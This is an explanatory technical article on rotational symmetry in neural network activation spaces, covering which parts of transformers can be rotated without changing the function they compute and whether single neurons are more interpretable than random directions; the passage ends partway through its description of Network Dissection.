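# Rotational symmetry and the meaning of individual neurons in neural networks

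## What does rotating an activation space change, and what does it leave alone?

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers called activations. A list of n activations is a vector, or a point in a space with n axes, and this space is the layer's *activation space*. The computer stores each vector as n coordinates along one set of axes, the *native basis*. Any other set of perpendicular axes through the same origin could describe the same points, and changing from one set to another is a rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection. A layer has rotational symmetry if the network could use any of these sets and still compute the same function.

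The symmetry matters to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Much of this work examines one neuron, or coordinate, at a time. A researcher collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. If the network would work equally well in rotated coordinates, its architecture gives no reason to expect that neuron to be more meaningful than a random direction.

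### Neurons, the residual stream and features

Most of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, then alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing itself and at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Each block takes its input from the stream through one matrix multiplication and adds its result back through another.

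An MLP block contains a second activation space. One matrix maps the stream vector to a longer hidden vector, a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) acts on each hidden coordinate separately, and another matrix maps the result back to the stream. Here, a *neuron* is one coordinate of the hidden vector after the function has acted, and a *residual coordinate* is one coordinate of the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has coordinates.

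A network that has to fit so much information into its activations is unlikely to give each item its own coordinate. Researchers usually model a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction. In the classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation vector in general as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the strengths of features f₁, f₂, … and W₁, W₂, … are their directions. What counts as a feature remains unsettled, and the paper considers three definitions without committing to any.

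This sum can include more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *superposition*, a network uses such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two of them are then seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all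 five, as a pentagon.

### The group of rotations

An n-by-n matrix Q is *orthogonal* if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose and I the identity matrix. Equivalently, its columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. For any two vectors x and y,

(Qx)ᵀ(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy

= xᵀIy = xᵀy.

A rotation Q preserves inner products. It therefore preserves lengths, because the length of x is the square root of xᵀx. It also preserves distances, because Qx − Qy = Q(x − y), and angles, because the cosine of an angle is an inner product divided by the product of two lengths. A weighted sum wᵀx keeps the same value if Q rotates both w and x.

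Several properties from the previous paragraphs therefore do not depend on the axes. Interference between two features depends on the inner product of their directions, so a rotated pentagon stores five features exactly as well as the original. Whether a representation uses superposition also depends only on the directions relative to one another. However, if the features lie along the axes, almost any rotation will move them out of alignment.

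Taking determinants of QᵀQ = I gives det(Q)² = 1, so the determinant is +1 or −1. Q is a rotation if its determinant is +1 and includes a reflection if it is −1. All such matrices form the orthogonal group O(n), and the rotations alone form the special orthogonal group SO(n). The matrices with determinant −1 do not form a group, because the product of any two of them is a rotation. The distinction rarely matters for interpretability, because every matrix in O(n) is either a rotation or a rotation combined with a sign flip of one coordinate, and the literature often calls all of O(n) "rotations".

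An n-by-n rotation matrix Q has n² entries, and the condition QᵀQ = I imposes n(n + 1)/2 separate equations (both sides are symmetric, so half of the off-diagonal equations repeat). This leaves n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is one angle in the plane and three in ordinary space. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studies a model with a 1,280-dimensional stream, where the native basis is one choice from a continuous family with 818,560 degrees of freedom.

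To ask whether that choice is special, researchers compare it with a random rotation, for which the standard distribution is the *Haar measure*. Mezzadri explains in *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups* that this is the only probability distribution on the group that stays the same when every matrix is multiplied by a fixed member of the group. It therefore gives equal weight to every region, as a uniform distribution does on a circle. To draw from it, one fills a matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, and uses the QR decomposition to split the matrix into an orthogonal factor Q and an upper-triangular factor R, with signs chosen so that the diagonal of R is positive. *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) gives this version for O(n); flipping the sign of one column of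 Q whenever its determinant is −1 yields a draw from SO(n). When Mezzadri left out the corresponding sign correction for complex matrices and drew 10,000 of them with a standard library routine, the resulting distribution was visibly non-uniform.

Researchers can also apply part of a rotation. Every rotation Q in n dimensions breaks down into turns in mutually perpendicular planes, and Qᵅ turns each plane by a fraction α of its full angle. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) uses this to move a network's coordinates gradually from the native basis at α = 0 to a random one at α = 1.

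The *signed permutation* matrices are the members of O(n) that only reorder the axes and flip some of their signs, leaving the set of axis lines unchanged. Each has exactly one non-zero entry in every row and column, and that entry is 1 or −1. There are finitely many of them, 2ⁿ·n! (8 in the plane and 48 in three dimensions), so a random rotation has probability zero of being one. An analysis that depends only on individual coordinates, and not on their order or sign, gives the same result after a signed permutation but may give a different one after a general rotation.

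### What depends on the axes

Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707). Its ordinary length, the L2 norm, is still √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, rises from 1 to 1.414. The largest coordinate falls from 1 to 0.707, and neither coordinate is zero any more.

In two dimensions, the points with L2 norm 1 form a circle, which looks the same after any rotation. The points with L1 norm 1 form a square with its corners on the axes, which looks the same only after quarter turns and reflections across the axes or the lines y = ±x. These symmetries of the L1 norm are the signed permutations, as they are in every dimension.

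*Kurtosis* measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For the n coordinates of one vector, with mean μ, it is

κ = [(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)⁴] / [(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)²]².

The fourth power makes a few extreme coordinates dominate the numerator. A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3, and *excess* kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so its Gaussian value is 0. Two coordinates are too few for the measure to be informative, so the table below adds a unit vector along one axis of a 100-dimensional space. Its values after a random rotation are typical, and they vary a little between draws.

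| Quantity | (1, 0) | Turned by 45° | Axis vector, 100 dimensions | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 norm | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | about 8 |
| Largest absolute coordinate | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | about 0.27 |
| Number of zeros | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | undefined (no spread) | 98 | about 3 |

Kurtosis falls from 98 to 3 because a random direction in many dimensions is, up to its length, a list of independent Gaussian numbers. Its coordinates therefore have roughly Gaussian tails, which is why kurtosis can be used as a test on trained models. A rotation can also make a vector sparser. Turning (0.707, 0.707) back by 45 degrees, for example, makes one coordinate zero and lowers the L1 norm. So sparsity depends on the axes as well as the vector.

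Representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare networks with one another or with brain recordings, can work from the Euclidean distances between the activations for different inputs. Rotation leaves these distances unchanged. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that such a comparison therefore cannot detect agreement between individual axes. It gives the same score to two networks whose units match one by one and to two whose units match only after a rotation.

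### Relabelling the coordinates and changing the network

"Rotating the activations" can mean three different operations. In the mildest, a researcher records the activations of a fixed network and multiplies the recorded vectors by Q before analysing them, which changes the description of the activations but not the network. Researchers use this operation in a *rotation control*, where they repeat an analysis on the rotated vectors. If the result is as good as before, it did not depend on the native basis.

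A researcher can also edit the network itself so that it stores rotated activations, and edit the next weights to compensate. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂O⁻¹, where O is an orthogonal matrix, changes the stored activations but leaves the function the same, because O⁻¹ cancels O.

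Rotating a network's activation space can change what each hidden unit does, and therefore a unit-by-unit description of the network, without changing the function it computes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) rotates a linear network with one input, three hidden units and one output onto the new axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. Suppose the input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). An input x then gives hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output x. The third unit carries the whole signal, the first is active but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is never active. After the rotation, the input weights are (0.707, −1.225, 0) and the output weights are (1.414, 0, 1.732). The output is still 0.707 × 1.414 × x = x, but now the first unit carries the signal, the second is active without affecting the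 output, and the third is never active.

The third operation rotates the activations without compensating for the rotation, or compensates only after a function that does not commute with it, such as ReLU. The network then generally computes a different function, so a drop in its accuracy is evidence about the network itself. A change in a kurtosis score after mere relabelling is evidence about how the activations lie relative to the native axes, but it cannot show that the network needs those axes.

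### Four senses of "privileged basis"

Researchers call a basis *privileged* when its axes differ from random directions in some relevant way, and they use the term for at least four such differences.

The axes of an activation space may be special in four ways. First, the architecture may privilege them. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) proposes a test for this. A layer passes, meaning that its architecture does not privilege a basis, if multiplying its vectors by a random invertible matrix and the next weights by the inverse leaves the model identical. Word embeddings pass and the residual stream nearly does, but a layer with an elementwise function such as ReLU or tanh fails. Second, training may make the weights or activations relate to the axes differently than to random directions, for example because a few coordinates take extreme values. Third, the axes may recur across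 separately trained networks, with units that respond to the same inputs. Fourth, the axes may align with human concepts, so that one unit tracks sentiment or grammatical number.

It is tempting to treat these as a ladder on which each rung supports the next. None of the steps is valid.

An elementwise function encourages features to align with the axes, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee alignment. Superposition works against it, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give every feature its own axis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring where activations cluster, likewise allows for several outcomes after training: activations may gather around the privileged axes, avoid them, or be spread without regard to them. Some axes can also become distinctive without being favored by the architecture. Elhage, Lasenby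 and Olah found coordinates with extreme values after training in the residual stream, where the architecture favors almost no particular directions.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a basis that matters within one network also recurs across networks. They took an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random orthogonal matrix to a layer just before its nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. Retraining did not restore the classifier's original performance. When they did this to successive layers, the error rose about as much as if those layers had random, untrained weights, so performance depended heavily on the orientation found in training. Yet networks trained from different random starting points did not arrive at the same orientation. Even after the best possible reordering of neurons, the match between two trained networks was far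 from perfect and hardly improved with width. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the match between two untrained ones.

*Soft Matching Distance* reports that image classifiers trained from different random seeds agree better in their native coordinates than after a random rotation. This is compatible with the finding of Brown and colleagues, who asked whether two networks are the same up to a reordering of neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* tests whether the native axes match better than arbitrary ones, which they can do while falling well short of a neuron-for-neuron match. Recurrence is therefore best read as a matter of degree. It also depends on circumstances outside any single network. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same two frozen early blocks, their later neurons matched much better. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect recurrence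 in some cases, which is that a hard task leaves few good solutions and so forces networks towards the same axes. If that is right, privileged axes recur across networks trained on hard tasks, but this follows from the difficulty of the task, not from the meaning of "privileged".

An axis can recur across networks without being intelligible. A unit could respond to the same odd mixture of cats and cars in every network and match no single concept. A recurring feature may also be one that people have no name for yet. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before any chemist understood it. De Varda and colleagues treat recurrence and content as independent claims, and add that a privileged axis may still respond to several unrelated things. The same rotation control can test both claims. The control is to match each unit of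 a target with the network's best-matching axis, rotate the network's coordinates, and match again. For recurrence, the target is another network or a brain; for content, it is a property that people have labelled.

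## Which parts of a network can be rotated without changing its output?

If a network's activations go directly into a matrix multiplication, that matrix can undo a rotation of them by including the inverse rotation. If a nonlinear function comes first, later weights can undo the rotation only if rotating the function's input has the same effect as applying some fixed matrix to its output. Both cases occur in transformers.

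### The hidden layer of an MLP block

In a hidden layer with two neurons, rotating the input x = (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.414, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation then turns into (0.707, 0.707). The results differ, so ReLU does not commute with this rotation.

No other matrix placed after ReLU can repair the difference, as the input (−1, 1) shows. ReLU normally turns it into (0, 1). If the input is rotated first, it becomes (−1.414, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The input (0, 0) also produces (0, 0) after rotation and ReLU. The rotated layer therefore gives the same output for two inputs that had different outputs in the original layer, and no later computation can distinguish them.

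In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) work out which matrices can be moved from the input of an elementwise function σ to its output, possibly becoming a different matrix. They define the *intertwiner group* of σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. For any such pair, multiplying the weights and biases before σ by A and the weights after it by B⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged.

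For nearly every function in use, this group is small. Differentiating entry i of σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) with respect to xⱼ gives

σ′(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(xⱼ).

We choose j so that aᵢⱼ is not zero and hold xⱼ at a value where the slope σ′(xⱼ) is not zero, which makes the right-hand side constant. If row i of A had another non-zero entry aᵢₖ, changing xₖ would change the left-hand side, because the slope of a nonlinear function varies. So each row of A has exactly one non-zero entry, and these entries must lie in different columns for A to be invertible. A is therefore a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix, so it can reorder the neurons and rescale each one, but it cannot mix them. The argument requires only that σ is neither constant nor linear and has a slope at all but finitely many points.

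The permitted scale factors depend on the activation function. ReLU allows any positive factor, because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) when a > 0, but it does not allow sign flips. Tanh allows sign flips, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), but no other rescaling. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, allows only permutations, though it comes fairly close to ReLU's scaling symmetry. For standard Gaussian inputs and a large factor a, Godfrey and colleagues estimate a root-mean-square difference of about 0.127a between GELU(ax) and a·GELU(x).

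The only members of O(n) that pass through ReLU or GELU are thus the n! permutations. Godfrey and colleagues also prove that any finite set of directions that the ReLU group maps onto itself must lie along the axes. A direction with two non-zero coordinates cannot belong to such a set, because rescaling one coordinate produces infinitely many new directions. The symmetry therefore determines the neuron axes independently of how the computer stores the numbers. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this might justify interpreting single neurons, and they test this on image classifiers.

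They also tested the symmetry on a five-layer image classifier with about 87 per cent accuracy. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. A random orthogonal matrix reduced accuracy significantly more than a random permutation combined with random positive scales. This shows that the drop in accuracy comes from mixing neurons and not just from disturbing a trained layer, which is relevant to the similar experiment by Brown, Vyas and Bansal.

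Many recent language models use a gated MLP such as SwiGLU, in which each hidden coordinate is the product of a gate, which has passed through a nonlinear function, and a plain weighted sum of the block's inputs. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that multiplying the weights of the plain sum by a factor c and dividing the neuron's output weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Because c can be negative, the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is arbitrary, and a researcher who collects only the highest activations may miss inputs that matter just as much.

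Activations can still be rotated after the nonlinear function. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a study of low-precision language models, notes that the next weight matrix can undo this rotation. The weights before the function cannot produce it, so the network needs an extra matrix multiplication each time it runs. Rotating recorded neuron activations is therefore a valid way to redescribe them, but it does not correspond to any setting of the original network's weights.

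### The residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. To see what follows, leave out normalisation for the moment. Let x be the stream vector before a block, so that the block replaces it with x + W_out f(W_in x). Here f stands for everything the block does between its input and output matrices, including the movement of information between tokens. At the end, an unembedding matrix U turns the final stream vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Now choose any invertible matrix A and edit the weights as follows:

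1. Multiply every embedding by A. The stream then starts as Ax instead of x.
2. Replace each W_in with W_in A⁻¹. The function f receives W_in A⁻¹Ax = W_in x, exactly as before.
3. Replace each W_out with AW_out, and multiply any output bias by A. The block then adds A times its old output, and the stream becomes Ax + AW_out f(W_in x) = A(x + W_out f(W_in x)).
4. Replace U with UA⁻¹. The last A cancels, and the logits are the same.

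Elhage and colleagues used this argument to explain why they expected individual residual coordinates to have no special meaning. The edit does not affect the neurons, because the nonlinear function in each MLP block still receives the same inputs.

Since A can be any invertible matrix, even lengths and angles would be arbitrary in this simplified network. For any two independent directions, one choice of A makes them perpendicular and another makes them nearly parallel. Normalisation removes some of this freedom.

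#### RMSNorm

In most current designs, each block works on a normalised copy of the stream. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n).

The denominator is the length of x divided by √n. An orthogonal matrix Q preserves length, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x), and the four steps work as before with Q in place of A. They do not work for a matrix that stretches some directions more than others. Doubling the first coordinate, for example, multiplies the length of (3, 4) by 1.44 but does not change the length of (0, 4). Normalisation would then shrink the two vectors by different factors, and no fixed matrix could correct for both. The only matrices that work are orthogonal matrices and their nonzero multiples. Normalisation therefore gives angles in the stream a meaning they would otherwise lack, but single coordinates still have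 none.

In practice, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Gains that differ between coordinates do not commute with a rotation. But multiplying by the gains is a linear step followed by another linear step, so one can multiply them into W_in and set them all to 1 without changing the function. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, does this before rotating. This rotational symmetry is a property of the function the network computes, and training need not preserve it. Training with the Adam optimizer, for example, depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

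The vector between RMSNorm and W_in can be transformed in more ways than the stream, because only a matrix multiplication follows it. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for making language models narrower, makes use of this. It uses general invertible matrices, which do not commute with RMSNorm, so it splits each one into an orthogonal factor that acts before the normalisation and a triangular factor that acts after it.

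#### LayerNorm

Older transformers, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales the vector. The subtraction depends on the axes. It turns (5, 5) into (0, 0). Rotating (5, 5) by 45 degrees gives (0, 7.07), and subtracting the mean from that gives (−3.54, 3.54).

Subtracting the mean multiplies x by M = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ, where **1** is the vector of n ones. M removes the component of x along **1** and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Without gains and offsets, LayerNorm therefore places every vector on a sphere within the hyperplane perpendicular to **1**, as *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes. Every rotation within that hyperplane commutes with this form of LayerNorm. For a stream of 1,280 coordinates, these rotations have 817,281 degrees of freedom, compared with 818,560 for all rotations of the stream.

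LayerNorm thus singles out one direction, which makes the same angle with all n coordinate axes. That direction gives no reason to prefer one coordinate over another, or over a random direction in the hyperplane. Elhage and colleagues accordingly describe LayerNorm's basis dependence as small.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove the dependence altogether by converting a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm network that computes the same function. The method multiplies the embeddings and every W_out by M, so that everything added to the stream has mean zero. The stream is the sum of these vectors, so it also has mean zero, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect. The output stays the same because LayerNorm would have removed the mean before every block and the final unembedding anyway. The method also folds LayerNorm's gains into the next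 weights and its offsets into the next biases. The stream of the resulting RMSNorm network can be rotated freely.

### One rotation for the whole stream

Ashkboos and colleagues call this symmetry *computational invariance*. They prove that multiplying the weights of an RMSNorm transformer by an orthogonal matrix and its transpose, as in the four steps above, gives an equivalent network. Every layer must use the same matrix because a skip connection adds the old stream vector to each block's output, and both must be in the same coordinates. If the skipped vector x were multiplied by Q₁ and the block's output y by Q₂, the sum would be Q₁x + Q₂y, which in general is not a rotated version of x + y.

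*SliceGPT* needed different rotations at different depths because the main directions of variation in the stream changed from block to block. It therefore inserted a matrix into each skip connection to convert one block's coordinates into the next block's. Unlike the other edits, this matrix cannot be merged into the existing weights, so it adds some computation.

With these rotations in place, the new axes at each depth are the principal components of the stream, and *SliceGPT* deletes those along which the activations vary least. With a quarter of the coordinates deleted, the language model LLAMA-2 70B kept 96 per cent of its average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and 99 per cent after brief further training. Without that training, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, rose from 3.32 to 4.60. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead deleted the columns with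 the smallest norms without rotating, perplexity climbed into the thousands after only a few deletions. A basis computed from the data is thus much better than the native one for finding which parts of the stream are expendable.

Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested how strictly the theorem's conditions apply by rotating a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters and recording the largest change in its next-token predictions. A shared rotation caused essentially no change with RMSNorm and a very small one with LayerNorm. Giving every matrix its own random rotation caused a much larger change. The LayerNorm result fits the algebra, since LayerNorm treats only one direction differently from the rest. But an untrained network is an easy case because its gains normally start at 1, so the test is probably a poor guide to a trained model whose gains haven't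 been folded into the weights. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model with a single gain for all coordinates, and its loss barely changed.

The choice of coordinates before training also made no visible difference to what language models could learn in experiments by Oskin (2026). In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin inserted fixed random rotations partway through the stream of 12-layer models and then trained them. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same average quality. The averages exclude runs that failed to converge, which also happened without any rotation.

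The weights still make some directions in the stream special. Oskin observes that the unembedding assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary, and that a component perpendicular to all of them has no direct effect on the prediction. If one rotates the stream and edits the weights to match, the token directions rotate too, and every angle between them and the activations stays the same. A claim that an activation vector points towards the direction for "Paris" therefore remains true after the rotation, but a claim about residual coordinate 417 does not, unless training has distinguished that coordinate in a way the architecture did not.

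### Inside an attention head

An attention block contains several heads, each with its own small activation spaces. A head computes a query vector q for the current token, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each token it can attend to. The inner product qᵀk is the score for a pair of tokens, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to the stream.

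Queries and keys affect the result only through their inner product. If one multiplies the query weights by an invertible matrix A and the key weights by (Aᵀ)⁻¹, the new score is

(Aq)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk.

Softmax is nonlinear, but it acts only on the scores, so changing the coordinates of q and k without changing the scores leaves its output the same. The value vectors v can also be multiplied by any invertible matrix B. The weighted average of the vectors Bv is B times the weighted average of the vectors v, and replacing W_O with W_O B⁻¹ cancels the B.

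*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that the only symmetries of a standard attention block are reordering the heads and changing the basis within a head. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads compute the same scores, which holds for almost all weights. A rotation that mixed the coordinates of two heads would therefore change the function. So the architecture singles out each head as a unit, but does not single out any coordinate inside it. One can study a head without choosing a basis by using the product of its query and key weights, which determines its scores, and the product of its value and output weights, which determines what information it moves.

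#### Rotary position embeddings

Most recent language models encode token order with *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which remove much of the freedom to transform the queries and keys. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. A cancels only if its transpose commutes with R at every distance. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that only matrices that rotate and rescale each pair separately meet this condition.

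For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the free parameters from 128² = 16,384 to 128, two for each of the 64 pairs. If only rotations are allowed, 64 of 8,128 angles remain. *GaugeQuant* judged these too few to even out extreme activations and left the queries and keys unchanged. No rotary matrix comes between the values and W_O, so the values' symmetry is unaffected.

RoPE creates an intermediate case between neurons and the residual stream. It rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed, so each pair has a distinct role, but the two axes within a pair are arbitrary. We can therefore ask what the fastest-rotating pair in a head does, but a single coordinate from that pair is no more meaningful than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

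Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The heads in a group must then share their transformations too. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free query-key parameters that remain when a model uses both techniques. By its formula, a layer with 32 query heads of 128 dimensions in 8 groups has 1,024 of these parameters, compared with 524,288 in the original design.

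### When an analysis overlooks a symmetry

Because of these symmetries, an analysis that depends on the stored weights can be misleading. Kim studied scores that engineers use to choose which attention heads to remove, which rank heads by the size of their gradients. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Kim proves that suitable factors can produce any ranking of the heads. In the largest pruning test, two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Because their rankings differed, 4 of the 22 heads removed were different, and accuracy after pruning was 94.84 per cent for one version and 50.92 per cent, close to guessing, for the other.

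That case used deliberately chosen factors. The eight public models Kim examined were already nearly balanced, needing factors between 0.837 and 1.077 to equalise the paired weights. But even the mildest rescalings tested changed the rankings. Balancing the weights before measuring, or measuring how the output changes when a head is removed, gave the same decisions for both versions in every test.

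The same difficulty affects comparisons between networks. Researchers often test whether two trained networks have learned similar solutions by averaging their weights and measuring how much worse the averaged network performs. If the networks store the same computation in different coordinates, averaging destroys it. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of small text and image models from different starting points. Matching the heads alone left roughly 62 to 91 per cent of the original increase in loss from averaging. When they also aligned the coordinates inside each head, 7 to 12 per cent remained. Most of the apparent difference between these layers was therefore a difference in coordinates.

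The evidence for whole networks is mixed. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned independently trained models using one orthogonal matrix for the residual stream, permutations for the neurons and a matching of the heads. They could then average image transformers and GPT-2 models with little or no loss in performance. Tran and colleagues did not find this on large datasets when they retrained entire models, though they note that failing to find a good alignment does not prove that none exists.

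The table lists the symmetries by location. In every row, "special" refers only to the architecture, and training may still make a coordinate distinctive.

| Place | Changes that preserve the function | What this says about single coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering; positive rescaling | Each neuron axis is special; its scale is arbitrary |
| MLP hidden layer with GELU | Reordering | Each neuron axis is special, and so is its scale |
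| MLP hidden layer with SwiGLU | Reordering; rescaling by any non-zero factor | Each neuron axis is special; its scale and sign are arbitrary |
| Residual stream without normalisation | Any invertible matrix, shared by all layers | None is special, and angles are arbitrary too |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any orthogonal matrix, shared by all layers, once the gains are in the next weights; overall rescaling | None is special, but angles are meaningful |
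| Residual stream with LayerNorm | As for RMSNorm, once the mean subtraction is in the earlier weights | None is special; the all-ones direction is, until one absorbs the subtraction |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix for each head, with the matching inverse on the keys | None is special; only the scores matter |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Turning and rescaling within each pair of coordinates | Each pair is special; the axes within it are not |
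| Values | Any invertible matrix for each head, or for each group that shares values | None is special |

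## Are single neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

The elementwise function in an MLP block singles out the neuron axes, but neurons may still be no easier for people to interpret than random directions in the same space. Researchers have tested this since 2013, first in image classifiers and then in language models. Their early conclusions conflicted, largely because they used different standards for calling a direction interpretable.

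### Judging a direction by its strongest inputs

The images that most activate a unit in an image classifier are those with the largest inner product of φ(x) and eᵢ, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x and eᵢ is the vector of length 1 along the unit's axis. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also ranked images using a random direction v in place of eᵢ.

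Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a classifier of handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The digits that most strongly activated one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those that most strongly activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs also formed related groups for both units and random directions. The researchers concluded that the native basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning is in the space as a whole.

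They judged the images by eye, without counting how many directions gave coherent groups or showing randomly chosen images for comparison. A viewer who will accept any shared property is likely to find one. For example, they labeled one unit "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which describes many digits.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, supplied the missing counts for a language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and took one 768-dimensional vector per sentence from the final layer. The entries of these vectors are residual coordinates, not neurons. For each coordinate and random direction they sampled, they collected the ten sentences with the highest values. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or randomly chosen.

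| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the true score for coordinates could be about 20 percentage points above or below the score for random directions. But the gap between both kinds of direction and the random sets is far too large to be chance, so top-ranked sentences do have something in common, whichever direction is used to rank them.

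Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and share a topic, even if the network doesn't use that direction. The patterns also changed from one collection of text to another. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages they described dated historical events, and in novels they described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

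Coordinates and random directions could have tied in BERT's final layer because the architecture barely distinguishes them there, or because nearly every direction can pass the test. The experiment cannot determine which explanation is correct. This weakness remained common after these two studies. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), crowdsourced evaluations of neuron descriptions still typically use only the highest-activating inputs.

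### Counting concept detectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the open-ended search for a pattern with a fixed list of concepts. One hypothesis they considered was that units are interpretable only because most directions are, in which case a rotation should leave the number of interpretable units about the same. The other was that training aligns concepts with units, in which case a rotation should reduce that number.

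A unit of a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, so its activations form a map. To score a unit, Bau and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded its map for every image in Broden, a collection they had assembled with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel.
2. They found the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked the regions above that level.
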